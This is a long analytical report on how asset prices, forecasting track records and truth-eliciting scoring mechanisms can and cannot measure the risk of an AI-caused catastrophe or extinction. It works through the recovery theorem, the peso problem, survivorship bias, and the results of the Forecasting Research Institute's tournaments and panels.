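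Gurdip Bakshi, Fousseni Chabi-Yo and Xiaohui Gao tested the condition directly in 2018, using options on futures for 30-year Treasury bonds. If the long bond's return is the reciprocal of the discount factor, its expected return should exceed the safe rate by roughly its risk-neutral variance, which can be estimated from option prices. This prediction can then be checked against actual bond returns. Bakshi, Chabi-Yo and Gao rejected restrictions of this kind, as well as the assumption that the martingale is constant.

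Jens Jackwerth and Marco Menner tested the method on the S&P 500 in *Does the Ross Recovery Theorem Work Empirically?* (2020). The recovered distributions were not compatible with the returns that followed, and they did not predict returns or how much prices varied. Adding economically sensible constraints made the results worse. Simpler forecasts, based on past returns or on an assumed investor with fixed risk aversion, passed the same tests. This is strong evidence against relying on the method for ordinary months. It is weaker evidence about crashes, which are too rare for a few decades of data to show whether 1.2% was a good forecast.

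Other economists have tried to relax Ross's assumptions. Sanford (2017), in *Recovery Theorem with a Multivariate Markov Chain*, lets the states depend on the volatility implied by options as well as on the level of the index, because a volatile market is more likely to move a long way. This addresses a weakness Ross acknowledged, but the method would still attribute any remaining h to belief.

*Generalized Recovery*, a 2016 working paper by Christian Skov Jensen, David Lando and Lasse Heje Pedersen, published in a journal in 2019, gives the most general version. It allows the probabilities of moving between states to change over time, and needs only the prices that start from today's state. With S states and T maturities, there are S × T prices. The unknowns are T × (S − 1) probabilities, S − 1 relative values of a dollar and one δ. There are enough prices when T is at least as large as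 S, so eleven states need at least eleven maturities. The value of a dollar must still depend only on the state, so a permanent loss remains a problem unless one assumes a formula for how that value changes with consumption, which brings back some of the assumptions about risk aversion that the theorem was meant to avoid.

### What the method does with extinction

The discussion so far covers only outcomes in which someone is left to be paid. Ross's paper has no example with a void outcome, but his method is easy to apply to one. The calculations below are original to this report.

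Go back to the calm and tense states, and add a 1% chance of extinction each year, whichever state the economy is in. A dollar promised for next year now arrives in only 99% of the futures in which it would have arrived before. Every price therefore falls by 1%:

| State now | Price of a dollar if next year is calm | If next year is tense |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 87.32 cents | 11.64 cents |
| Tense | 40.43 cents | 48.51 cents |

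The eigenvector is the same as before, with z equal to 1 in the calm state and 0.833 in the tense one, because multiplying a whole table by 0.99 changes only its eigenvalue. In the calm row,

0.8732 + 0.1164 × 0.833 = 0.9702,

and the tense row gives the same figure. The method returns the probabilities of 90% and 10%, and of 50% and 50%, exactly. It also gets the value of a dollar right. But it puts δ at 0.9702, which is 0.98 × 0.99. The analyst concludes that investors are a little more impatient than they are, and that extinction is not among the outcomes they consider.

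The hazard disappears when the method requires the probabilities in each row to add up to one. They actually add up to 0.99, since there's a 1% chance that the economy ends up in no state at all, and the method can only absorb the missing 1% into δ. The same thing happens in the version by Jensen and colleagues, which discounts a payment t years away by δ^t, because a constant hazard compounds in the same way.

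Someone who knew that the true δ was 0.98 could divide 0.9702 by it to get 0.99, which implies a 1% hazard. Borovička and colleagues show that the eigenvalue gives the yield on a bond that matures in the very distant future, here 3.1% instead of the 2.0% it would be without the hazard. When the hazard is the same in every state, option prices therefore add no information beyond long-term interest rates, which can't be used to separate hazard from impatience either. The estimates are also too rough to detect a hazard this small. Ross's quarterly δ of 1.0018 comes to 1.007 a year, and his monthly δ of 0.9977 comes to 0.973. These two estimates, made with the same method from the same day's prices, differ by more than three percentage points a year, over three times the hazard in the example.

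### When some states are more dangerous

The risk of extinction would probably not be constant. It might be higher, for example, during an arms race between AI developers than when governments cooperate. Suppose this risk depends on the state at the start of the year, and the chances of moving between states, given survival, stay as they were. Each row of prices then shrinks by its own factor, and the eigenvector changes.

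| Yearly hazard when calm | When tense | Recovered chance of calm turning tense | Of tense staying tense | Recovered value of a dollar when tense | Recovered δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 1.20 | 0.980 |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 1.20 | 0.970 |
| 1% | 5% | 9.4% | 48.3% | 1.28 | 0.964 |
| 0% | 20% | 7.2% | 41.2% | 1.71 | 0.951 |

The true values in every row are 10%, 50%, 1.20 and 0.98. The more dangerous the tense state is, the lower the method's estimate of its probability. In the last row, investors who see a 20% yearly risk of extinction in tense times appear to expect fewer and shorter tense periods than they do, and to be more risk-averse than they are.

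This happens because people in a dangerous state demand very high interest, since they may not live to collect, and the method treats a high rate as a sign that money is temporarily scarce. It therefore raises the value of a dollar in that state and lowers the state's probability to match. The recovered probabilities are exactly the chances of moving between states given that humanity survives into the distant future, and most of the histories in which it does avoid the dangerous state. An analyst using them to measure how worried investors are about an arms race would get a forecast that assumes survival.

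An analyst could not detect this error from the output. Any table of positive prices has exactly one all-positive eigenvector, so the method always finds probabilities that fit the prices perfectly, whether or not its assumptions hold. A δ above one, like Ross's quarterly figure, is a sign that something is wrong, but extinction risk lowers δ, so it would not produce this sign.

### The footnote on absorbing states

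According to a footnote in Ross's published paper, an earlier draft extended the theorem to an economy with an absorbing state, meaning a state that the economy can enter but never leave, such as extinction.

Ross's 2011 draft does contain such a proof, and it mentions that the absorbing state might be the most calamitous one. But the proof requires a positive price, inside that state, for a dollar delivered there a year later. For the theorem to recover the value of a dollar in the absorbing state as well, this price must be higher than the eigenvalue of the table for the remaining states. People must therefore still be alive and trading after the calamity, so the proof covers permanent ruin but not extinction.

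For permanent ruin it works very well. Replace the 1% yearly chance of extinction with a 1% chance of a lasting collapse, after which a dollar is worth ten times its calm value. The four prices in the last price table don't change at all, because ruin takes away the same 1% of futures that extinction did. But there are now three more prices. A dollar in ruin next year costs 9.8 cents in a calm year and 8.2 cents in a tense one, and people already in ruin pay 98 cents for a dollar a year later. Since 0.98 is above 0.9702, the condition holds. The method returns a δ of 0.98 and a probability of ruin of

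0.098 ÷ (0.98 × 10) = 1%.

The two economies are equally dangerous, and claims that pay in a calm or tense year have the same prices in both. Only the prices of claims that pay in ruin differ. In the economy where ruin means extinction, those claims are worth nothing, so the extended theorem gives a solution only for the surviving states, again with δ = 0.9702, and assigns extinction a probability of zero.

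Permanent ruin does not break the method here, as the repeated 40% losses did, because it happens only once and has a state of its own. In practice, though, an analyst would have to infer the 98-cent price from today's long-dated options, since no one has traded options from inside a ruined economy. If those options don't have exercise prices low enough to cover the ruin, the analyst is left with the same four prices and the same δ of 0.9702. A survivable disaster below the lowest exercise price then shows up only as impatience, just as extinction does. Ross's approach of grouping it with the lowest traded state would keep the disaster in the analysis but give far too low a value of money there.

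## Checking forecasts against a record without the catastrophe

Ross's recovered probability of a severe crash was more than ten times what the record of past returns suggested. Either his method exaggerates the risk, or investors were right to allow for crashes that the record happened not to contain. The same doubt arises whenever someone checks a price or forecast of a rare event against what later happened. Judging prices or forecasts against a record that lacks the rare event they allowed for is an error economists call the peso problem.

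### The Mexican peso

For more than twenty years the Mexican government held the peso at a fixed rate against the dollar. In the 1970s, Mexican banks paid much higher interest than American ones, and traders would only agree to buy pesos at a later date for less than the official rate. Anyone who compared these prices with what followed would have found that traders kept expecting a fall that never came. Then, in 1976, the government let the peso float, and it lost 46% of its value.

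Milton Friedman usually gets credit for the name "peso problem", though nobody has traced its exact origin. He had explained the interest gap as fear of a devaluation. *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior* (Obstfeld, 1987) credits Kenneth Rogoff as the first to notice how the episode affects tests of whether a market forecasts well. Krasker published the first journal article on it in 1980, and José Saúl Lizondo later built a formal model of the peso market.

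Suppose traders correctly think that the peg has a 2% chance of breaking each month, and that the peso would then lose 46%. If they want no extra reward for risk, pesos worth 100 cents today will cost, for delivery in a month,

0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 54 = 99.08 cents.

In every month that the peg holds, this forecast is 0.92 cents too low. In the month when it breaks, the forecast is 45.08 cents too high, which cancels 49 of the small errors. Over a typical fifty months, the market is right on average. But a researcher with two years of data has a 62% chance of seeing only the small errors. Standard tests estimate uncertainty from how much the errors vary, and the small errors don't vary at all, so the researcher would conclude with great confidence that the market is biased.

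Obstfeld showed that the distortion can be worse than a steady bias. Between 1975 and 1985, the dollar's exchange rates with the yen, French franc, German mark and pound tended to move in the opposite direction to the one forward prices implied. In his model, traders fear that the central bank will suddenly print a lot of money, and the longer it doesn't, the smaller the increase they expect. Each quiet month therefore reassures them a little and the currency rises, even though they were right to allow for a fall. A researcher who saw only quiet months would conclude that the market's forecasts had the wrong direction, when they were the best possible. Obstfeld calls this a problem of small samples. Solving it requires a record of many similar episodes, including some in which the feared event happened.

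### What the carry trade pays for

Speculators in the carry trade borrow in currencies with low interest rates and lend in currencies with high ones. Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* that spreading the trade equally over twenty currencies earned 4.8% a year between 1976 and 2009, with about a third of the volatility of American shares. The profits were not reliably related to share prices, consumption or other usual measures of risk.

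To find out whether fear of a rare event could explain the profits, they compared the ordinary trade with a version that includes options to cap the loss. For six currencies from 1987 to 2009, the ordinary trade earned 2.96% a year and the insured one 1.58%. If investors are content with both trades, each must satisfy

(1 − p) × average gain in normal months = p × w × loss in the rare event,

where p is the monthly chance of the event. Both trades face the same p and the same w, so a trade that gains twice as much in normal months must also lose twice as much in the event. The insured trade can lose only what the options cost, about 1.05% of the bet. The ordinary trade gained roughly twice as much a month (0.25% against 0.13%), so it should lose about 2%. After adjusting for ordinary risks, Burnside and colleagues put the loss at 2.2%.

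This loss is surprisingly small, given that the twenty-currency trade lost 8.9% in March 1991 alone. A loss this small can justify the profits only if money is extremely valuable when the loss happens, and how valuable it must be depends on how rare the event is. The last column converts w into a fall in consumption, assuming a risk aversion of 4.

| Chance of the event each month | Chance of none in 268 months | w | Fall in consumption that gives this w |
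|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 68% | 93 | 68% |
| 0.37% | 37% | 35 | 59% |
| 1.11% | 5% | 12 | 46% |

Burnside and colleagues prefer a probability of 0.14%, from a study of consumption disasters in 24 countries. The w of 93 would then require consumption to fall further than in any of Barro's sixty collapses.

They knew that their method can always find some loss and some w that fit the profits, so they repeated it with shares. Buying American shares with borrowed money earned 6.9% a year over the same period, and insuring them with options turned that into a loss of 4.8%. These figures imply a fall of about 19% in the rare event and a w of 68, which is not significantly different from 93. The agreement is encouraging, but the test was weak, because the standard error on the 93 is 47.5 and a wide range of answers from the stock market would have counted as agreement. Shares had also fallen by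 23% in October 1987, inside the sample, so the estimated loss was not new for shares either. The rare event differs only in how badly people need money when it comes, which a record of returns doesn't show directly.

An investor who sells protection against a survivable AI disaster could therefore earn steady profits for decades and seem to have found a mispriced contract. For extinction, w is zero, so there is no premium to collect, however probable extinction is. If a market ignored the risk of extinction completely, its record would show no error from doing so while anyone was alive to check.

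### An excuse for any failed model

Critics can fairly complain that a theorist can excuse a failed model by pointing to a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Obstfeld recounts Robert Flood and Peter Garber's point that a speculative bubble looks exactly like a sensible response to a change people have good reason to expect. Someone who predicted an AI catastrophe every year could keep excusing the failed predictions in the same way.

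The defence is more credible when it has checkable consequences. If traders fear a large loss, for example, insurance against it should be expensive. David Bates examined options on the mark and the yen from 1984 to 1992 and argued that fear of large losses could not explain the puzzling behaviour of exchange rates. Burnside and colleagues regard his result as consistent with theirs. Traders should also grow less fearful as quiet years pass, so the apparent profits should shrink. The evidence on this is mixed. Karen Lewis estimated in 1989 that slow learning of this kind accounted for about half of the market's underprediction of the dollar in the early 1980s. But Vivek Moorthy simulated a rule for trading interest-rate futures on American employment news and found profits per trade about four times higher in 1988–1993 than in 1985–1987.

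Neither check works for extinction, so someone who cites the peso problem to defend a high estimate of that risk may be right but has to support the estimate with something other than prices.

### Markets that survived to be studied

A record can also mislead if it includes only survivors. Most of what economists know about long-run returns comes from the United States, whose stock market was never wiped out. In *Survival*, Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) studied the effect of seeing only the markets that lasted by modelling share prices as a random walk that ends if it falls to a certain floor. The walks that never hit the floor have higher average returns than the whole group, and the difference grows as the floor rises.

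In *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, Goetzmann (2000) reports returns that he and Philippe Jorion collected for 39 countries over much of the twentieth century. American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation from 1921 to 1996, compared with a median of 0.8% elsewhere. The gap narrows to about one percentage point when larger economies get more weight. Goetzmann concludes that survival does not explain the whole equity premium, but that American history is too optimistic a guide to the future. The effect of survival was far larger in eleven developing countries, whose markets returned 1.3% a year before foreign investors began to treat them as investable and 23.7% a year afterwards.

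Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, object that a large bias would require an unrealistically high chance of failure. In the simple case where a failed market loses everything, the survivors' average return exceeds the true average by roughly the yearly chance of failure. For survival alone to explain the six-point equity premium in Mehra and Prescott's ninety-year record, the chance of failure would have to be nearly 6% a year, and a market facing that risk would last ninety years only about once in two hundred tries. A one-point bias requires a yearly risk of only 1%, and a market facing that risk would last ninety years 40% of the time. So Li and Xu have a strong case against survival as the main explanation of the premium, but a weaker one against a modest bias.

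Researchers can reduce this bias by including failures in their data. In *Stocks for the long run?*, Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2022) used data from 39 developed countries from 1841 to 2019 and estimated a 12% chance that a diversified investor would lose money after inflation over thirty years, about ten times their estimate from American data alone. Nobody can do the same for human extinction, because the only record available comes from a world where humanity survived.

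### How long a quiet record must be

If the annual chance of a catastrophe is h, the chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − h)ⁿ. By the usual statistical convention, a researcher can reject a value of h once (1 − h)ⁿ falls below 5%.

| Yearly hazard | Chance of 10 quiet years | Of 30 quiet years | Quiet years needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | about 2,990 |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | about 298 |
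| 2% | 82% | 55% | about 148 |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | about 58 |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | about 28 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of years needed to check a forecast is three divided by the annual hazard. Researchers can get enough data on disasters that strike one country at a time by pooling countries. Barro did this, but the two world wars hit many countries together, so his 3,500 country-years contain less information than 3,500 independent observations would. Pooling doesn't help with a global catastrophe, because each year provides only one observation.

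For AI, the years before anyone builds a system capable of causing a catastrophe provide no evidence about the hazard afterwards. If the first such system existed today, a researcher would have to wait until the 2170s without a catastrophe to reject a forecast of a constant 2% annual hazard. If the forecast hazard rose over time, the early years would be even less informative.

### Scoring the people who warned

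Consider two forecasters who give a yearly probability of catastrophe for ten years, during which none happens. One says 5% each time and the other 0.1%. Their total squared errors are

10 × 0.05² = 0.025 and 10 × 0.001² = 0.00001.

The first forecaster's error is 2,500 times the second's, but that ratio greatly exaggerates the evidence against her. Ten years without a catastrophe had a 60% chance of occurring if she was right and a 99% chance if he was. Someone who had thought the two equally credible beforehand should now put 62% on his forecast and 38% on hers.

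If people survive the catastrophe, her score can recover. In the year it happens, her squared error is about 0.90 and his is about 1.00, and that difference makes up for her worse scores in 38 quiet years. After an extinction, nobody is left to score the forecasts, so even if 5% is the true hazard, her score is worse than his in every record anyone will read.

Choosing forecasters by score therefore favours people who give low numbers. Suppose a contest has 100 ordinary questions, each a coin flip, and a large field of equally skilled forecasters whose answers are each five points too high or too low at random. The contest also includes the ten yearly questions about AI. Half the field answers 5% to these, half answers 0.1%, and no catastrophe happens. If the organisers pick the top 2%, as the Good Judgment Project did, 53% of the winners under the Brier score come from the half that said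 0.1%. Under a logarithmic score, which penalises the 5% answers more heavily relative to the luck on other questions, 77% do. The Brier figure also rises to 77% if the contest includes ten yearly questions on each of ten separate catastrophes and none happens.

So a few questions about catastrophe hardly matter in a contest scored by Brier's rule, while a long list of them, or a logarithmic score, can filter out most of the people who are worried. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suspect an opposite selection effect before any scoring begins, in which people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting or to work on AI. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

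### What a good record on other questions is worth

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different questions. They calculate that one would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score. The 1% floor affects only one question in a hundred, and only slightly, so luck on the other questions hides its effect.

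Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under either scoring rule. If all the questions are about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand are enough. A simpler check is to look at all the events to which a forecaster gave a 1% chance. If none of 300 such events happened, the forecasts were probably too high, since that would occur only 5% of the time if 1% were right. A track record can therefore reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks, at least in forecasters who answer many questions about unlikely events.

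They also think the logarithmic score encourages people to overstate rare risks. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, which no later success can offset. This incentive applies to disasters that leave the forecasting site running, but not to extinction.

Their other objection is harder to answer. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it, because skill at forecasting elections doesn't carry over to alien landings. An AI catastrophe is also unlike anything anyone has a record of forecasting. A forecaster might be right about 300 unlikely elections, mergers and storms, and still give a probability of AI catastrophe that is far too high or too low.

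The best argument for relying on good forecasters anyway is that their record shows more than luck with familiar subjects. Someone whose 1% events happen about 1% of the time, and whose 5% events happen about 5% of the time, can tell small probabilities apart and put accurate numbers on them. Forecasters trained to combine evidence and avoid common biases have also outperformed subject experts on other topics, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. If two people have studied the arguments about AI equally carefully, and only one has such a record, it seems reasonable to give that person's number more weight, but not to treat it as accurate to within a factor of ten.

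How much weight a good forecasting record deserves depends on where the forecasters disagree. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of AI that can do nearly all human work by 2040 at 50%. One thinks such AI would cause a catastrophe in 20% of cases and the other in 0.2%, so their overall estimates are 10% and 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is measurable, so a good record on milestones supports the 50%. But the hundredfold disagreement comes entirely from how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe, and neither forecaster has a record on that question.

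## Scoring forecasts that no outcome will settle

Two forecasters who disagree a hundredfold about the probability that advanced AI would wipe out humanity can't settle their disagreement by waiting. Paying them afterwards can reward only the one who gave the lower probability, because no one would be left to collect if humanity were wiped out. Some economists and computer scientists instead pay forecasters immediately, based on how each answer compares with other people's answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such schemes.

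A payment made now is worth the same to the forecaster whatever happens later, so w no longer affects the best report. But the forecaster earns more by guessing what others will say, which may differ from what the forecaster believes.

### Predicting another group's median

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme in which an organiser splits skilled forecasters into two groups that can't talk to each other. Each person's prize shrinks as the squared distance between their forecast and the other group's median grows. If that median is 8% for an AI catastrophe, a forecast of 10% has a squared error of 0.0004, and a forecast of zero has a squared error of 0.0064, sixteen times as large. A worried person therefore has no reason to say zero unless they expect the other group to say zero.

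A forecaster does best to report the median they expect from the other group. That median matches their own credence if they think the other group is as well informed as they are and equally likely to err in either direction.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues show what can go wrong using an example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. Any of these answers is stable once everyone gives it, because anyone who switches alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and all three believe that careful work leads to the same answer, only 500 million is stable. The scheme therefore relies on forecasters with strong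 records and reputations to protect.

Evidence that only one person has is also a problem, because using it moves that person's forecast away from the group's. A large team remedies this. If each of 50 people on the other side has an independent 10% chance of finding the same obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Forecasters may also care about the truth for its own sake. In a simplified form of the paper's model, the best report is an average of the forecaster's credence and the median forecast they expect, weighted by how much they care about honesty and the prize. Someone who believes 20% and expects a median of 2% reports 11% if the two matter equally, and 3.8% if the prize matters nine times as much. Karger, Monrad and colleagues avoid this compromise by assuming that everyone's evidence is unbiased, so that people expect others to agree with them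 on average. But people can't expect this agreement if they already know that the other group disagrees with them.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, an organiser asks people what they observed and uses each answer to predict somebody else's. Suppose several inspectors each test the same AI system once, and all agree beforehand that 20% of such systems are dangerous. The test raises an alarm for 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. By Bayes' rule, an inspector should put the chance that a colleague saw an alarm at 57% if she saw one herself and 14% if she didn't. The organiser asks only "Did you see an alarm?", turns the answer into a forecast of 57% or 14%, and gives that forecast a Brier score against the report of a randomly chosen colleague.

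The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the 20%, 80% and 10%. Each inspector reports whether they saw an alarm and predicts what share of their colleagues will say they did. An answer earns the logarithm of a ratio: the share of inspectors who gave it, divided by the geometric average of the shares they predicted. A second payment rewards accurate predictions. If the system is dangerous, 80% of inspectors report an alarm and the average prediction is about 43%, so reporting an alarm earns ln(80 ÷ 43), or about 0.63. Inspectors who saw an alarm expect to earn more by saying so, because they have evidence of danger that others may lack and therefore expect alarms to be more common than people predict.

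The table gives the average payment an inspector can expect when all the others are honest. For the truth serum, it leaves out the payment for predictions, which doesn't depend on the inspector's own answer.

| Method | What the inspector saw | Payment for saying "alarm" | Payment for saying "no alarm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | Alarm | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Peer prediction | No alarm | 0.70 | 0.88 |
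| Truth serum | Alarm | 0.27 | −0.57 |
| Truth serum | No alarm | −0.40 | 0.06 |

Honesty scores best in every row, but only if the others are honest too. Under peer prediction, if every inspector says "no alarm" regardless of the test, each earns 0.98, compared with an average of 0.85 when all are honest. Under the truth serum, if everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the actual and predicted shares are equal and everyone scores zero. An honest group also averages zero, because in the standard version the group's scores always add up to zero.

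Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game many times. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, while a comparison group on a fixed wage was more truthful. This is a harsh test because the game made cheating easy and honesty required no effort. Later designs make honesty the best-paid arrangement by asking each person many similar questions, but a one-off question about extinction has no similar questions.

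Experiments on the truth serum mostly test the effect of telling participants that honest answers will earn the most. Researchers rarely explain the formula, which few people could follow. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it works rather well. In one study by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when nothing depended on the answer and 47% when told that honesty paid. People whose donations were real gave 44%. Promising that honesty pays might also improve answers about extinction, but the promise is true only if everyone else is honest and the serum's assumptions hold.

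The serum can produce odd scores when its assumptions don't hold. In one attempt to use it for long-range forecasts of energy prices, experts who predicted that the price of oil in Australia would rise by 11% to 25% would have earned high scores, as would those who predicted a rise above 50%. Those who predicted a rise between these ranges would have earned negative scores.

### Markets that settle themselves

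Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let forecasters arrive one at a time, each seeing all earlier forecasts. After each report the market ends with a fixed small probability. The last few people receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns

r × ln(q ÷ q₀) + (1 − r) × ln[(1 − q) ÷ (1 − q₀)],

where q₀ is the forecast they found, q is the forecast they left, and r is the final one. Someone who moves the forecast from 5% to 10% earns 0.036 if the market ends at 12% and loses 0.024 if it ends at 4%. An organiser who wants an average of 20 scored forecasters and five on the flat fee would end the market with a probability of 1 in 25 after each report.

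The final forecaster knows everything the earlier ones revealed and a little more, so an honest forecaster has no reason to expect the final figure to be higher or lower than their own. Forecasters do have some incentive to mislead those who come later, because the score is higher when the final forecast is more certain. The unscored group at the end reduces the effect of misleading others, and with enough people in it, honesty is each forecaster's best strategy, provided the others are honest. If everyone repeats the current forecast, nobody improves on it and they all score zero, which is less than they would earn by being honest. In this respect the design is clearly better than peer prediction.

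The guarantee depends on forecasters starting from the same probabilities and having evidence that is independent given the truth. Debates about AI risk fit these conditions poorly, because many people draw on the same few arguments. Suppose an essay justifies doubling the odds of catastrophe, which would move a 5% forecast to 9.5%. If five forecasters have read it and each treats the earlier reports as fresh evidence, they will double the odds five times and move the market to 63%. All five have answered honestly, and scoring them against the final forecast will not reveal the mistake.

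### Tests on questions that did resolve

The best evidence for any of these methods comes from Karger and colleagues, who tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. They forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes on accuracy, another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and a control group knew that winners would be drawn by lottery.

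| Prizes for | Median error, relative to the control group's average |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the outcome | −0.53 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Luck only | −0.34 |

Errors are in standard deviations. The difference between the first two groups could easily be due to chance, and both did better than the control group. When participants had to give a whole range for each quantity, outcome scoring was better by a small but statistically significant margin.

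This is good evidence that people try as hard to match skilled forecasters as to match reality. But as Lehmann notes, the study did not really test two equal groups predicting each other. The superforecasters competed for prizes based on outcomes, which tied their answers to the truth and gave participants good reason to trust them. On extinction questions, the group being predicted cannot be scored on an outcome either.

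Lehmann also reports a 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues on unlikely events, which are closer to catastrophes. Compared with no scoring, scoring people against the group's combined forecast improved their accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. In another study, people could do extra work to get a clue about which of two boxes was correct. They did the most work when they bet on the truth, less when they bet on other people's answers, and least when they were paid a flat fee.

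Self-settling markets have been tested less. In a play-money experiment by Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, they estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as ordinary markets did, but few participants passed the comprehension check, so they may not have noticed the difference between the two kinds of market. In a smaller study of 78 people, self-settling markets did slightly worse than an ordinary one, and no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

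### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring to score forecasts of catastrophes in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers paid for accuracy and gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

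The tournament scores forecasts for years up to 2030 on what happens. For later years, it used reciprocal scoring, according to the institute's account of the AI forecasts. Participants gave their own probabilities and predicted what the superforecasters and experts would say. Those who predicted these groups' answers most accurately earned the highest reciprocal scores. The table shows the median of participants' own probabilities. A catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

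| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A score that arrives after 2030 gives people a reason to answer zero for extinction by 2030, though the incentive is tiny at probabilities this low. That incentive disappears for 2050 and 2100, but the reciprocal payment rewarded predictions of other people's answers, so people earned nothing directly for their own probabilities. The 2.13% and the 12% are therefore best read as sincere answers from people the organisers paid to research the subject.

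The organisers had hoped that expert knowledge and forecasting skill would produce agreed numbers, but after months of argument the groups still disagreed in most categories of risk, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other, and that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were in the long run.

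That second finding helps explain a pattern in the scores. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave a median probability of 1.82% for catastrophe by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts overall. If people who are good at predicting other people's forecasts are also good at predicting events, the lower numbers deserve more weight. But superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so their advantage could come from familiarity.

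### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and they were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

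Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so it gives little reason to trust either group's estimate for 2100. The errors on AI progress matter more, because the risk estimates partly depend on how soon powerful AI arrives. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Even on that assumption, the superforecasters' estimate was a sixth of the experts', so most of their disagreement must be about what such AI would do.

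A later study focused on this disagreement by bringing together 22 people with opposing views. According to its summary, the worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the institute began a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, which it describes in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. LEAP stands for Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The ninth round closed in June 2026 and asked for the probability of a catastrophe from AI, with the same 10% threshold, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. Slow progress leaves AI as a capable assistant, and rapid progress makes it at least equal to the best humans in mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these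 medians for experts:

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A reader who accepts these figures and thinks the two assumptions equally likely should put the risk by 2100 at 6%. Experts put the chance that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 62%, and superforecasters put it at 70%. The panel differs from the 2022 group, so a comparison with the earlier 12% can't show whether experts have become less worried.

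One LEAP question shows how easily a forecast of opinion passes for a forecast of events. The first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works out how far such questions can drift apart. Take someone who believes rapid progress is 23% likely, and thinks the panel would vote "rapid" 90% of the time if it happened and 20% of the time if it didn't. That person should put the chance of a "rapid" vote at

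0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%.

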